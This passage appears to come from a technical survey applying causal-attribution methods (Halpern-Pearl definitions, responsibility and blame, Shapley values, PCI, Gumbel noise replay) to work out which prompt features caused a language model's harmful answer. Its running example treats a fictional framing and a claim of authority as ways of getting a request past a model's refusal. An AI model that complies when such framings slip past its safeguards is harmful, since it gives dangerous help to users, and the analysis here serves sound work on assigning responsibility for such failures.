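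The productive definition also rejects the odd profession and the two refusals in the prompt examples as causes. In both cases, a smaller set of the changes that would make the feature matter could prevent the harm without it. Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge that the definition does not solve bogus prevention, which they leave to a separate theory of normality. They say that every purely structural definition counts the antidote as a cause, although under Halpern's modified definition it is only part of one.

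The next table gives the verdicts for prompt features that seem to have contributed nothing. It uses the simplest equations for each case, without the extra mediator for the missing ban.

| Feature | In an irreducible edit made by deletion or replacement? | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition | Productive definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer in French, with FR and EN | No | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
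| The same instruction, with both filters down | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| Licence that triggers and satisfies a check | No | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Jailbreak against a missing ban | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Profile that gives the odd profession | No | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Two refusals among 19 examples | No | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

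The productive definition also has weaknesses. It covers only single-variable causes, so when P and S overdetermine the harm, it would list them separately and would not show that both must be removed to prevent it. Its verdicts can also change when we add variables. Halpern proved that Halpern-Pearl verdicts can switch back and forth endlessly as a model becomes more detailed. Lee and Bareinboim prove that their definition's verdicts do not do this in Halpern's example, but whether greater detail always preserves them is still an open question.

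### Which errors matter for attributing harm

For someone repairing a prompt, most of these mistakes waste time but are easy to discover. A developer who deletes the instruction to answer in French will get the same harmful answer in English. The mistake about the refusals is more dangerous, because deleting them removes a safeguard. This is a good reason to avoid the original and updated definitions.

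When we assign responsibility, a false cause can put blame on the wrong person. A company that told its chatbot to answer in French would share responsibility for a harm that its instruction did not affect. Missing a real cause would be worse in a case of preemption. If we used the Beckers-Vennekens definition to handle switches correctly, we would clear the person who wrote the fictional framing that actually got past the safeguard.

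We can avoid both errors in these examples by using the modified definition with mediators, but accepting a prompt feature only if it also belongs to at least one irreducible edit. The framing passes this check because {P, S} is such an edit. The features in the table fail because none of them belongs to one, as long as we only delete or replace what is already in the prompt. The check follows from the equations and has not been tested on real prompts. It would also wrongly reject a framing that preempted a backup outside the prompt, such as a fault in the model that would have produced the same answer anyway. No edit to the framing or to any other cover story would then stop the harm, and only evidence from inside the system could show that the framing got the request through.

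In the case of the jailbreak against a missing ban, the user tried to get around a safeguard. An investigator may well want to record the attempt because it bears on responsibility, but it did not cause the harm. Listing it as a cause could distract the developer from the ban that should have been there.

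## Choosing the features, the outcome and the treatment of randomness

The prompts in the last few sections came with features, outcomes and equations already chosen. With a real prompt, an investigator has to choose these, and different choices can give different causes for the same answer.

### How large a feature should be

Features can be larger than words or sentences. Goethals and colleagues suggest that businesses may want to use a section of a company policy or an entire document as a feature.

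The choice of features can create or remove overdetermination. In the running example, H = R ∧ (P ∨ S), the irreducible edits are {R} and {P, S}. If an investigator instead treats everything except the request as a single feature, the cover story C, the equation becomes H = R ∧ C and the irreducible edits are {R} and {C}. The cover story is then a but-for cause, even though the prompt and the language model are the same.

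Smaller units have the opposite effect. Suppose the fictional framing consists of two sentences, P₁ and P₂. If either sentence is enough to make the request look like fiction, {P, S} becomes {P₁, P₂, S}. If both are needed, {P, S} splits into {P₁, S} and {P₂, S}. Dividing the request into words can cause a more practical problem, because masking one word, such as the name of a chemical, may make the whole request harmless. If the request contains several such words, a search that stops after five explanations could list only those words and never reach the fictional framing.

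No single way of dividing a prompt into features suits every purpose. To assign responsibility, we should at least avoid features that combine text by different people. If the developer wrote the framing and the user wrote the claim of authority, treating them as one cover story prevents us from distinguishing the developer's contribution from the user's.

### What to put in its place

To test whether a sentence mattered, we have to say what the prompt would have contained instead. We could delete the sentence, cover it with underscores or substitute another one, and each is a different intervention. Goethals and colleagues point out that underscores, unlike deletion, show the model that text is hidden.

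Suppose the claim of authority is "As a doctor, I need to know this", and the prompt has no fictional framing. Deleting the sentence tests whether making the claim, rather than giving no reason, made a difference. Changing "doctor" to "teacher" tests whether the particular profession mattered. Changing the sentence to "I practise medicine and need to know this" keeps the content and tests only the wording. If the model helps anyone who names a respectable profession, only the deletion prevents the harmful output. The three results are consistent because each change tests something different.

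The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that some alternative value prevent the outcome, so the more alternatives we allow, the easier it is for a feature to count as a cause. An investigator who tries fifty rewrites of an innocent sentence may find one that makes the model refuse, perhaps because the new version sounds threatening. The refusal would then be due to what the rewrite added, not what it removed. It's therefore safer to choose the replacements before running any tests.

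### Features that cannot change separately

The proof that irreducible edits and actual causes coincide in a flat model assumes that we can change each feature without altering the others. This isn't possible for some features. For example, we can't remove a user's claim to be a doctor and keep their claim to be a cardiologist, because every cardiologist is a doctor. A prompt that did this would be contradictory, and we would learn little about either claim from the model's reaction to the contradiction. It's better to use one feature with three values: no medical claim, doctor and cardiologist.

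Tone is harder to separate from the other features because it runs through the whole prompt. To make a polite prompt blunt, we have to rewrite the request and the claim of authority too. If the harm then disappears, the cause could be the change in tone or an accidental change in meaning. A second rewrite that changes just as many words but stays polite would help to distinguish these two explanations.

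Replacing one feature can also make another meaningless. Suppose the framing describes a novel about a chemist, and we replace a request about explosives with one about tax forms. The framing no longer fits the request, and the model may respond to the mismatch. A question about how the chemist cleans her laboratory would be a better replacement.

### How finely to describe the outcome

If the outcome is the exact text of the answer, almost any edit changes it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest, reproducing the random choices behind the original text. The new story began almost the same way, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone and full of regret. Changing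 the ship's name or deleting the word "trusty" also altered the story.

By this standard, the captain's name and the word "trusty" were both but-for causes of the original text. A coarser description reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it, since changing the name also turned a sad ending into a happy one.

If the outcome is "some harmful answer", many different texts count as the same outcome, so the framing and the claim become redundant with each other. Removing only one of them may change the wording, but the answer is still harmful.

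We can also specify which alternative we are comparing the outcome with. Let O be the model's response in the running example. O is a harmful answer if the request is present with the framing or the claim, a refusal if the request is present with neither, and a harmless answer if we replace the request. To ask why the model complied instead of refusing, we change AC2 to require that the intervention produce a refusal, not just prevent the harmful answer. Removing P and S meets this condition, but replacing R no longer does, because it leads to a harmless answer instead of a refusal.

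| Outcome to explain | Irreducible edits |
|---|---|
| This exact text | {R}, {P} and {S}, if each removal changes the wording |
| Some harmful answer | {R} and {P, S} |
| A harmful answer instead of a refusal | {P, S} |
| A harmful answer instead of a harmless one | {R} |

These results follow from the equations, not from tests on a language model. They suggest that asking why the model didn't refuse is a simple remedy for the weakness of the smallest edit. That edit was {R} when the outcome was "some harmful answer", but for this question it is {P, S}, which doesn't include the request. We still need mediators to separate preemption from overdetermination.

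### When the classifier is wrong

In practice, H records a classifier's label for the answer. Goethals and colleagues assume that the classifier is accurate enough, and add that a person could label the answers instead. If the classifier's mistakes were equally common for every version of the prompt, they would mainly make differences between versions harder to detect. Mistakes that depend on the edit are worse, because they can make a feature look like a cause when it isn't.

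An instruction to answer in French can wrongly appear to prevent harm if the classifier recognises harm only in English. The model may give an equally harmful answer in either language, but the classifier flags only the English one. A fictional framing can have the same effect if the classifier misses dangerous instructions when a character speaks them. A classifier with good overall accuracy could still have either fault, so people should check a sample of answers from each version of the prompt.

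### Would, might and how often

In the Halpern-Pearl definition, the context determines the value of every variable. But when a language model samples its answer, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most work on actual causation offers little help here because, according to *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024), the vast majority of it covers only deterministic systems.

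One way to avoid the problem is to explain a score over many runs, as Goethals and colleagues do. For a given prompt and model, the underlying rate of harm is a fixed number, so "the rate is above 5 in 100" can serve as an outcome in a deterministic causal model. The explanation then depends on the choice of score and threshold. In one example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories in response to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, which was the target, but many stories were still negative. If the target had been to make very negative stories rare, the search would have given a different explanation or none.

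A rate describes the prompt, but an investigator may want to explain one particular answer, which requires knowing what would have happened on that occasion without the framing. Beckers distinguishes two versions of the but-for test that are equivalent in deterministic models but not in random ones. The first requires that changing the feature would certainly have changed the outcome, while the second, which he prefers, requires only that it might have changed the outcome.

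Neither version works well on its own for harmful answers. After an edit, a sampled model often still has a small chance of producing harm, so few features pass the "would" test. It also often has some chance of refusing, so most features pass the "might" test, including irrelevant ones. We therefore need the probability that the harm would have been absent, which two main proposals calculate differently.

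### Replaying the noise

Chatzi and colleagues separate the randomness from the rest of the calculation. Their sampler gives every token t at step i a random number Uᵢ,ₜ, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token

Tᵢ = the t that maximises log Dᵢ,ₜ + Uᵢ,ₜ,

where Dᵢ,ₜ is the probability that the network gives to t. This "Gumbel-max" rule picks each token with exactly the probability that the network gave it. Once we fix the random numbers, the prompt completely determines the answer. We can treat the numbers as part of the context and apply the Halpern-Pearl definition as before.

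Suppose the first token determines whether the model complies or refuses, and the probability of complying is 0.20. On one run, the random numbers are 2.0 for complying and 0.1 for refusing. The totals are log 0.20 + 2.0 = 0.39 for complying and log 0.80 + 0.1 = −0.12 for refusing, so the model complies. Removing the framing lowers the probability of complying to 0.04. With the same random numbers, the totals are −1.22 and 0.06, so the model refuses. The framing was therefore a but-for cause on this run. If the random number for complying had been 4.0, the model would have complied with or without the framing, so the framing would not have been a but-for cause.

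Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step so that they can recreate the same random numbers later with almost no overhead. Tutorial slides from MPI-SWS, the Max Planck institute where they work, give an example in which a model generates a sentence saying that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "green" and reuse the same random numbers, the sentence keeps its form but ends with the trees instead of the sea.

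Most investigators will have a transcript but no record of the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to sample noise that could have produced a given text. At each position, they draw a total (score plus noise) for the token that appeared, then draw totals for all the other tokens from distributions truncated to stay below it. Subtracting the network's scores leaves the noise. Many noise samples fit the same transcript, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual answers. It also requires access to the network's scores, which the providers of closed models may not offer. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses noise recovered in this way to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

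The main argument for replay is that it changes only the prompt. If we edit the prompt and also draw new random numbers, a different answer could be due to the edit or the new numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about changes to the model itself. They want each text and its counterfactual to form a "minimal pair" that differs only because of the intervention.

Replaying the noise keeps regenerated text closer to the original, but small differences still accumulate. Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated everything after it. For both models they tested, the new answers differed less from the originals, on average, with replayed noise than with new noise. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise that had produced 75 sentences placing it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences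 mentioned Rome as the location, and unrelated details also changed. Once two answers have diverged, using the same noise at each position does little to keep everything else equal.

### Why the choice of sampler matters

Replay also depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate this with a sampler that lays the possible results end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks a random point. Suppose an action gives results 1 to 4 the probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and result 2 occurs. Another action would have given them 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the results are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random point gives result 3 under the other action. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives result 4. Both samplers produce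 the same probabilities under each action, so we can't learn which counterfactual is right from data on how often each result occurs.

The first of these answers is especially strange, because the second action made result 3 less likely and left the probability of result 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose we observed result i, and an intervention changes its probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′. The result can switch to j only if

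pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ.

In other words, j must have become more likely relative to i. The Gumbel-max rule satisfies this condition, which is partly why Chatzi and colleagues chose it. They acknowledge that stability is not appropriate for every application, and that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break the guarantee.

### Running the edited prompt afresh

Beckers argues that none of this is necessary. In a July 2026 version of his paper on language models as nondeterministic causal models, he claims that we can find out what a model might have said simply by running the edited prompt. In symbols, if prompt x produced answer y, the probability that prompt x* would have produced y* is

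P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*).

The original answer y doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Developers intend the sampler to be truly random, so a causal model should treat each token as a random draw and not as the product of hidden numbers.
2. In such a causal model, observing a draw tells us only what happened under the conditions that actually held. It tells us nothing about what would have happened under other conditions.
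3. Every token in an answer depends on the whole prompt. If the prompt had been different, every draw would have taken place under different conditions, so the original answer tells us nothing about any of them.

The second step comes from a general theory in Beckers's *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), which drops the requirement that a context have only one possible result. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) defines counterfactuals differently from Beckers and claims that only its definition preserves the predictive power of causal statements.

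Computers generate their "random" numbers with a fixed procedure, so a defender of replay could object that real samplers are not random. Beckers replies that relying on this procedure makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. If the procedure starts from the current time, what the model would have said to another prompt could depend on whether we imagine asking on Tuesday or Wednesday. He also notes that Gumbel-max replay replaces the samplers that models normally use with one chosen for its convenient properties.

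Beckers adds that replay makes answers close to the original more likely, so edits that change the outcome are harder to find. Replay can also shift probabilities for reasons unrelated to stability. In one example, an intervention makes the observed result impossible and gives two new results probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Gumbel-max replay changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing in the observation makes either result more likely.

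His approach works with any model, including closed ones, which is a great practical advantage. But it gives odd results for edits that do nothing. Suppose a prompt leads to harm in 20 runs out of 100, and deleting a stray comma leaves the rate at 20. On one run with the comma, the model gives a harmful answer. A fresh run without it has an 80% chance of being harmless, so we would conclude that the harm would probably not have happened without the comma. With replay, if a single token determines whether the answer is harmful, the harm would certainly have happened anyway. This seems to be the best argument for replay, at least when we want to explain a single answer.

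Beckers says stability can be added to his approach by excluding the results that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This gives the right answer about the comma. However, an edit that lowered the rate only from 20% to 19% would still appear to have an 81% chance of preventing the harm.

The adjusted probabilities can also fail to match the measured rates. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of harm from 20% to 4%. After a harmful run, the adjusted chance of harm is 4%. After a harmless run it is zero, because stability rules out a switch to harm. Averaged over all runs, the predicted rate is 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 0.8%, but the measured rate is 4%.

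### A worked case: from 20 to 4 in 100

Suppose again that removing the fictional framing lowers the rate of harm from 20 to 4 in 100, and that we have one harmful answer from the original prompt. We want the probability that the framing was a but-for cause of that answer. Tian and Pearl (2013) call this the probability of necessity, or PN, in *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000. It is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the feature, given that both were present.

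Let p₁ be the rate of harm with the feature and p₀ the rate without it. Then

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₀ = 0.04, the lower bound is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80 and the upper bound is 0.20/0.20 = 1. The reasoning is the same as for the appeals to authority that Meincke and colleagues tested. If the four runs that are harmful without the framing are all among the twenty that are harmful with it, the framing was necessary in the other 16. If all four are harmless with the framing, it was necessary in all twenty.

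The bounds assume what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which means that the other factors affecting the outcome don't also determine whether the feature is present. This holds when the investigator sets the prompt and the sampler's noise doesn't depend on that choice. It might not hold when comparing prompts written by different users, since people who add a fictional framing may also make worse requests. The bounds don't require an assumption about how the sampler works, but narrowing them does.

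One such assumption is monotonicity, that adding the framing never turns a harmful answer into a harmless one. The four runs that are still harmful without the framing must then be among the twenty that were harmful with it, so PN is exactly 1 − p₀/p₁ = 0.80. Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when both the feature and the outcome have two values. Gumbel-max replay therefore gives 0.80 if a single token decides between compliance and refusal. For longer answers, stability applies to each token but not to the label "harmful", so replay could give a different value.

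Running the edited prompt afresh gives 1 − p₀ = 0.96, because the original answer has no effect on the calculation. This is also within the bounds. In this case, the methods agree that the framing was probably necessary, but they come apart when an edit has less effect:

| Rate of harm after the edit, from 20 in 100 | Bounds on PN | Replay, with one deciding token | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
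| 15 in 100 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 20 in 100 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the framing passes a "more likely than not" test for responsibility with a fresh run but fails it with replay. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a feature to at least double the risk, which guarantees that PN is at least 0.5. An edit that lowers the rate from 20 to 15 doesn't meet that standard. When the data allow both verdicts, reporting the bounds seems fairer than choosing a method that hides the disagreement. Partial knowledge of how the feature affects the outcome may narrow the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use it.

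When an edit makes the outcome much less likely, as here, the lower bound on such probabilities is informative. Beckers argues that these probabilities can be "entirely unbounded" if we treat the model as deterministic, but in his example the edit makes the outcome more likely.

The bounds also assume that the two rates are exact. If each rate comes from only 100 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the lower bound of 0.80 is about 0.44 to 0.93. Classifier errors can also change the bound. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured rates would be 19.6% and 5.5% instead of 20% and 4%, and the lower bound would fall to 0.72.

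### Overdetermination when answers are random

Randomness also affects the search for sets of features. Suppose that out of every 100 runs, harm occurs in 20 with both the framing and the claim of authority, 18 with only the claim, 18 with only the framing, and 1 with neither. The two features then seem largely redundant.

We assume monotonicity for both features and give every version of the prompt the same noise. Of the 20 harmful runs, removing the framing alone prevents the harm in 2, removing the claim alone prevents it in 2, and removing both prevents it in 19. So in at least 15 runs (17 if the same two runs are affected by either removal), preventing the harm requires both removals, and {P, S} is an actual cause. In the few runs where removing one feature is enough, that feature is an actual cause by itself. The actual cause can therefore differ between two harmful answers to the same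 prompt.

Suppose someone tests one harmful answer by running each edited prompt once, with new noise each time. To identify {P, S} as irreducible, they would need a harmful answer without the framing, another without the claim, and a harmless one without both. The chance of getting all three is 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.99, or about 3%. Most of the time, removing only one feature would appear to be enough, because harmful answers are rare.

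Running each version many times and comparing the rates avoids this mistake. Neither removal alone brings the rate below a threshold of 5 in 100, but the two together do. An investigator who can't replay the noise can still detect this overdetermination from the rates, even without knowing which harmful answers took both removals to prevent.

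## Measuring how much each feature contributed

The definitions so far only determine whether a prompt feature is part of a cause. In the running example, H = R ∧ (P ∨ S), the harmful request, the fictional framing and the claim of authority all qualify. Yet replacing the request alone stops the harm, while removing the framing alone does not. To compare features, we need to measure how much each one contributed.

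### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure how close a cause is to being a but-for cause. The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on X. If X = x is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

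In the running example, R has responsibility 1. The harmful answer depends on the framing only after we remove the claim, so P has responsibility 1/2, and so does S. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) extends the measure to the updated definition and cites experiments in which it roughly matched how people assign responsibility.

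The modified definition doesn't let us change variables outside the cause, so the formula needs restating. Halpern recommended combining his 2015 definition with degrees of responsibility but gave no new formula. A natural choice is 1/m, where m is the number of events in the smallest actual cause that includes X = x. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) translates the original measure similarly, as the inverse of the size of the smallest responsible group.

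In a flat model, the two formulas agree as long as removing more features never brings the harm back. Suppose the harm depends on X after we remove k other features. Removing X as well stops the harm, so these k + 1 features contain an irreducible edit. That edit must include X, because removing the other k alone does not stop the harm, so m is at most k + 1. Conversely, if X belongs to an irreducible edit with m members, removing the other m − 1 makes the harm depend on X, so k + 1 is at most m.

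The formulas can disagree when some features encourage the harmful output and others discourage it. This happens with the earlier prompt that had 17 examples of compliance and two refusals, where the model could also have changed the subject. Under the original definition, each compliant example has responsibility 1/8 and each refusal has 1/9, so the refusals look almost as responsible for the harm as the examples that encouraged it. Under the modified definition, each compliant example still has responsibility 1/8, but each refusal has 0.

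In a layered model, holding a mediator at its actual value doesn't count as a change. If the framing (P) preempts the claim (S), P therefore has responsibility 1 and S has 0. Chockler and Halpern similarly give Suzy's throw responsibility 1/2 in the model with only the throws and 1 in the model that also includes whose rock hit. They add that her responsibility falls back to 1/2 if we refuse to consider a case where Billy misses an intact bottle. The same objection applies to the framing's score of 1.

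### Degree of blame

Calculating responsibility requires knowing all the facts and how they are connected. People often act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to be the one with live bullets, each has blame 1/10.

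Suppose a user adds a claim of authority to a harmful request without being able to see the app's standing instructions, and thinks there is an even chance that those instructions contain the fictional framing. The claim would have responsibility 1 if the framing were absent and 1/2 if it were present, so the user's blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the framing was there and the two features overdetermined the answer, the user's blame of 0.75 is higher than their responsibility of 0.5.

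Suppose the developer who wrote the framing expected one conversation in 100 to include such a request, and a quarter of those to include a claim of authority. The developer's blame for harm in any one conversation is 0.01 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.009. This is much lower than the user's 0.75, but the developer's choice affects every conversation, so over a million conversations the expected responsibility adds up to 8,750.

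Blame can also help compare causes of unequal strength. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 80 kg was enough to kill them, only A is a cause under the modified definition, although the law would typically hold that B contributed too. Suppose B thought the lethal amount was equally likely to be 50, 80 or 120 kg. B's responsibility would then be 1/2, 0 or 1 respectively, so its blame is the average, 1/2. By the same calculation, A's blame is 5/6. An investigator who doesn't know how much persuasion a model needed could compare a strong appeal with a weak one in the same way.

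The result depends on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories consider what people believed before acting, what they should have believed, and what they believe afterwards. Their measure also leaves out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral blame.

### Shapley values

Responsibility depends only on the smallest cause that a feature belongs to. In the earlier prompt about dog ownership, the irreducible edits appeared to be {I, C} and {I, Q}, so the outcome was I ∨ (C ∧ Q). All three sentences have responsibility 1/2, even though only I belongs to both edits. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* makes this objection and instead uses the Shapley value, which reflects every cause that a feature belongs to.

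Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. To apply it to a prompt, we start with none of the features and add them one at a time. We do this in every possible order and credit each feature with the change in the outcome when we add it. If v(T) is the outcome when only the features in T are present, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

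φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum covers all n! orders and B is the set of features that come before i. The running example has six orders:

| Order | Feature whose addition produces the harm |
|---|---|
| R, P, S | P |
| R, S, P | S |
| P, R, S | R |
| S, R, P | R |
| P, S, R | R |
| S, P, R | R |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for R and 1/6 each for P and S. They add up to 1, so they suit questions about how to divide a fixed amount, such as compensation. A developer can instead use the degrees of responsibility, which are 1 for R and 1/2 each for P and S, to see how many changes it takes to stop the harm.

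The sentences about dogs have the same Shapley values, 2/3 for I and 1/6 each for C and Q. But I was enough by itself and not necessary, while R was necessary and not enough by itself. Responsibility distinguishes these roles, which the Shapley value can't do, because it is 1 for R and 1/2 for I.

Now suppose a prompt contains five equally strong nudges towards a harmful answer, and any three are enough. To stop the harm, we must remove three of them, and there are ten ways to choose which. Someone who reported only one smallest edit would name three nudges and omit two that mattered just as much. Each nudge has responsibility 1/3 and Shapley value 1/5. If we vary how many nudges the harm requires, only the responsibility changes:

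| Nudges required, out of five | Irreducible edits | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Shapley values also fail to detect preemption if we calculate them only from the prompt and the answer. For any given prompt, the flat model and both layered models give the same answer, so v is the same in all three. P and S each get 1/6 even if the framing kept the language model from using the claim. Asking why the model complied instead of refusing doesn't help, because we then keep R in place and P and S still get equal shares, now 1/2 each.

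### Averaging over witnesses

The Halpern-Pearl definition counts a feature as a cause if even one witness shows that the outcome depends on it, however far-fetched the witness. Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the problem in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* with two fires at a gas station. In one, someone drops a lit match beside the pump. In the other, they drop it two hundred feet away, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. The match is a cause of both fires, but the person seems less responsible for the second.

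Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), replaces the search for one witness with an average over many. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, had already proposed considering all the alternative states of a system at once. PCI scores a feature X as follows:

1. Draw values for the random factors in the causal model.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes X, and a set of mediators to hold at their actual values.
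3. Run the causal model with the suspects at their actual values, then with alternative values. Keep the random factors and the held mediators the same in both runs.
4. Score 1 if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat many times, average the scores, and multiply by the probability that a randomly drawn set of suspects would include X.

If the outcome is a number, such as a harm rating, step 4 can instead measure how much further the second run's outcome is from the actual outcome than the first run's. Urbaniak and colleagues did something similar with a simulated epidemic that exceeded a limit on peak infections. The but-for test could not separate the effects of lockdowns and masks, but PCI assigned lockdowns about twice as much responsibility as masks.

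### The loan that Alice did not get

The main example is a variation on the fictional bank that rejected Alice, a woman with bad credit, without checking her score. In this version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects everyone else. It accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and rejects 10% of the women who pass.

Urbaniak and colleagues compare PCI with several other measures, including SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to a model's predictions. SHAP uses typical values from the data for the features left out of each group. Causal SHAP uses the values that those features would have taken if someone had set the others by intervention. The scores for Alice's rejection are:

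| Method | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP and causal SHAP, two features | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal SHAP, with "failed a check" as a third feature | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| PCI without mediators | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI with "failed a check" as a mediator | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Only the last method ranks gender above credit. (The published PCI scores multiply two separate averages. The procedure above uses the same draws for both runs and gives 0.394 and 0.298 with the mediator, so the ranking is the same.) The methods also differ on Bob, a man with bad credit who was rejected. SHAP gives gender a score of the same size for Bob as for Alice, but with the opposite sign. PCI gives gender only 0.019 for Bob, because his credit was the main reason he was rejected.

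Credit still gets a substantial PCI score of 0.298 for Alice. Urbaniak and colleagues intend a preempted cause to keep some responsibility because it might not actually have been blocked. In this version, the bank checks a woman's credit in 20% of cases, and Alice's might have been one of them. But that possibility explains little of the score, because only 0.030 comes from changing credit alone. The rest comes from draws that change gender and credit together.

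Suppose the bank's records prove that it never checked Alice. Restricting the calculation to cases without a check gives 0.44 for gender and 0.29 for credit, so credit's score hardly falls. Credit would have no role under Halpern's definition, because AC3 removes it from any set in which changing gender is enough, but PCI has no such step when it averages over pairs. If we change only one feature at a time, gender's original score is about four times credit's, and credit's score falls to zero once we know there was no check. However, this version can't detect overdetermination, which appears only when we change features together.

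The same trade-off affects prompts. We keep R in place, use P and S as the suspects, and treat the model's acceptance of the user's authority (A) as the mediator. If the three possible sets of suspects are equally likely and we hold A fixed half the time, the PCI scores are:

| Causal model | Framing (P) | Claim (S) |
|---|---|---|
| P preempts S | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| P and S overdetermine the harm | 1/6 | 1/6 |

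PCI correctly ranks the framing above the claim in the preemption case. But the claim scores higher when it did nothing (1/3) than when it was part of the cause (1/6), so we can use these scores to rank features within one causal model, but not to compare a feature's contribution across incidents.

### How well PCI matches actual causation

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on what PCI samples, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. When those conditions don't hold, a feature that isn't a cause can also have a positive score, as the preempted claim did with 1/3. If PCI samples one feature at a time in that example, the framing has a positive score and the claim has a score of zero, which agrees with Halpern's definition.

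They also built an artificial causal model that contained a but-for cause, overdetermined causes, a preempted cause and an irrelevant variable. PCI's scores matched the expected verdicts in all ten comparisons. Each comparison only required the difference between scores to exceed the sampling noise, so the test supports PCI's rankings more than the sizes of its scores.

Another test used a chain in which a signal X affects M, which affects the outcome Y. SHAP met three of seven requirements, causal SHAP met four and PCI met all seven. SHAP gave Y some responsibility for X because Y helps predict X, which is a serious error in a causal measure. The requirement that M score higher than X is less persuasive, since Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite ranking would be just as principled.

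Like the modified definition, PCI needs a causal model that already contains the right mediators, and it can't distinguish between causal models that fit the same data equally well.

Averaging can also hide a real cause. If holding only one of twenty mediators fixed would reveal that the harm depends on the framing, and we pick one at random each time, 19 out of 20 draws will miss the dependence on average. More draws would make the estimate more precise, but the average would still be low, so an investigator might mistake a cause that is hard to detect for one that contributed little.

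### Counterfactual Shapley values

*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a different way to combine Shapley values with causal models. The method starts from the observed case and switches its features, one at a time, to values drawn from another typical case. It repeats this for every order of the features, and each feature's score is the average change in the outcome when that feature switches. Unlike causal SHAP, the method uses everything observed about the case, including the outcome.

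For a single feature that is either present or absent, the value is the probability of necessity multiplied by the probability that the feature would normally have been absent. When rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, each gets some credit even though neither is a but-for cause. In the running example, if the typical case contains none of the three features, the values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

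Lee and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. One classifier converted coloured digits to greyscale before identifying them, so colour could not affect its answer. Counterfactual Shapley values correctly assigned zero credit to colour, while ordinary Shapley values were the same for this classifier as for another that did use colour.

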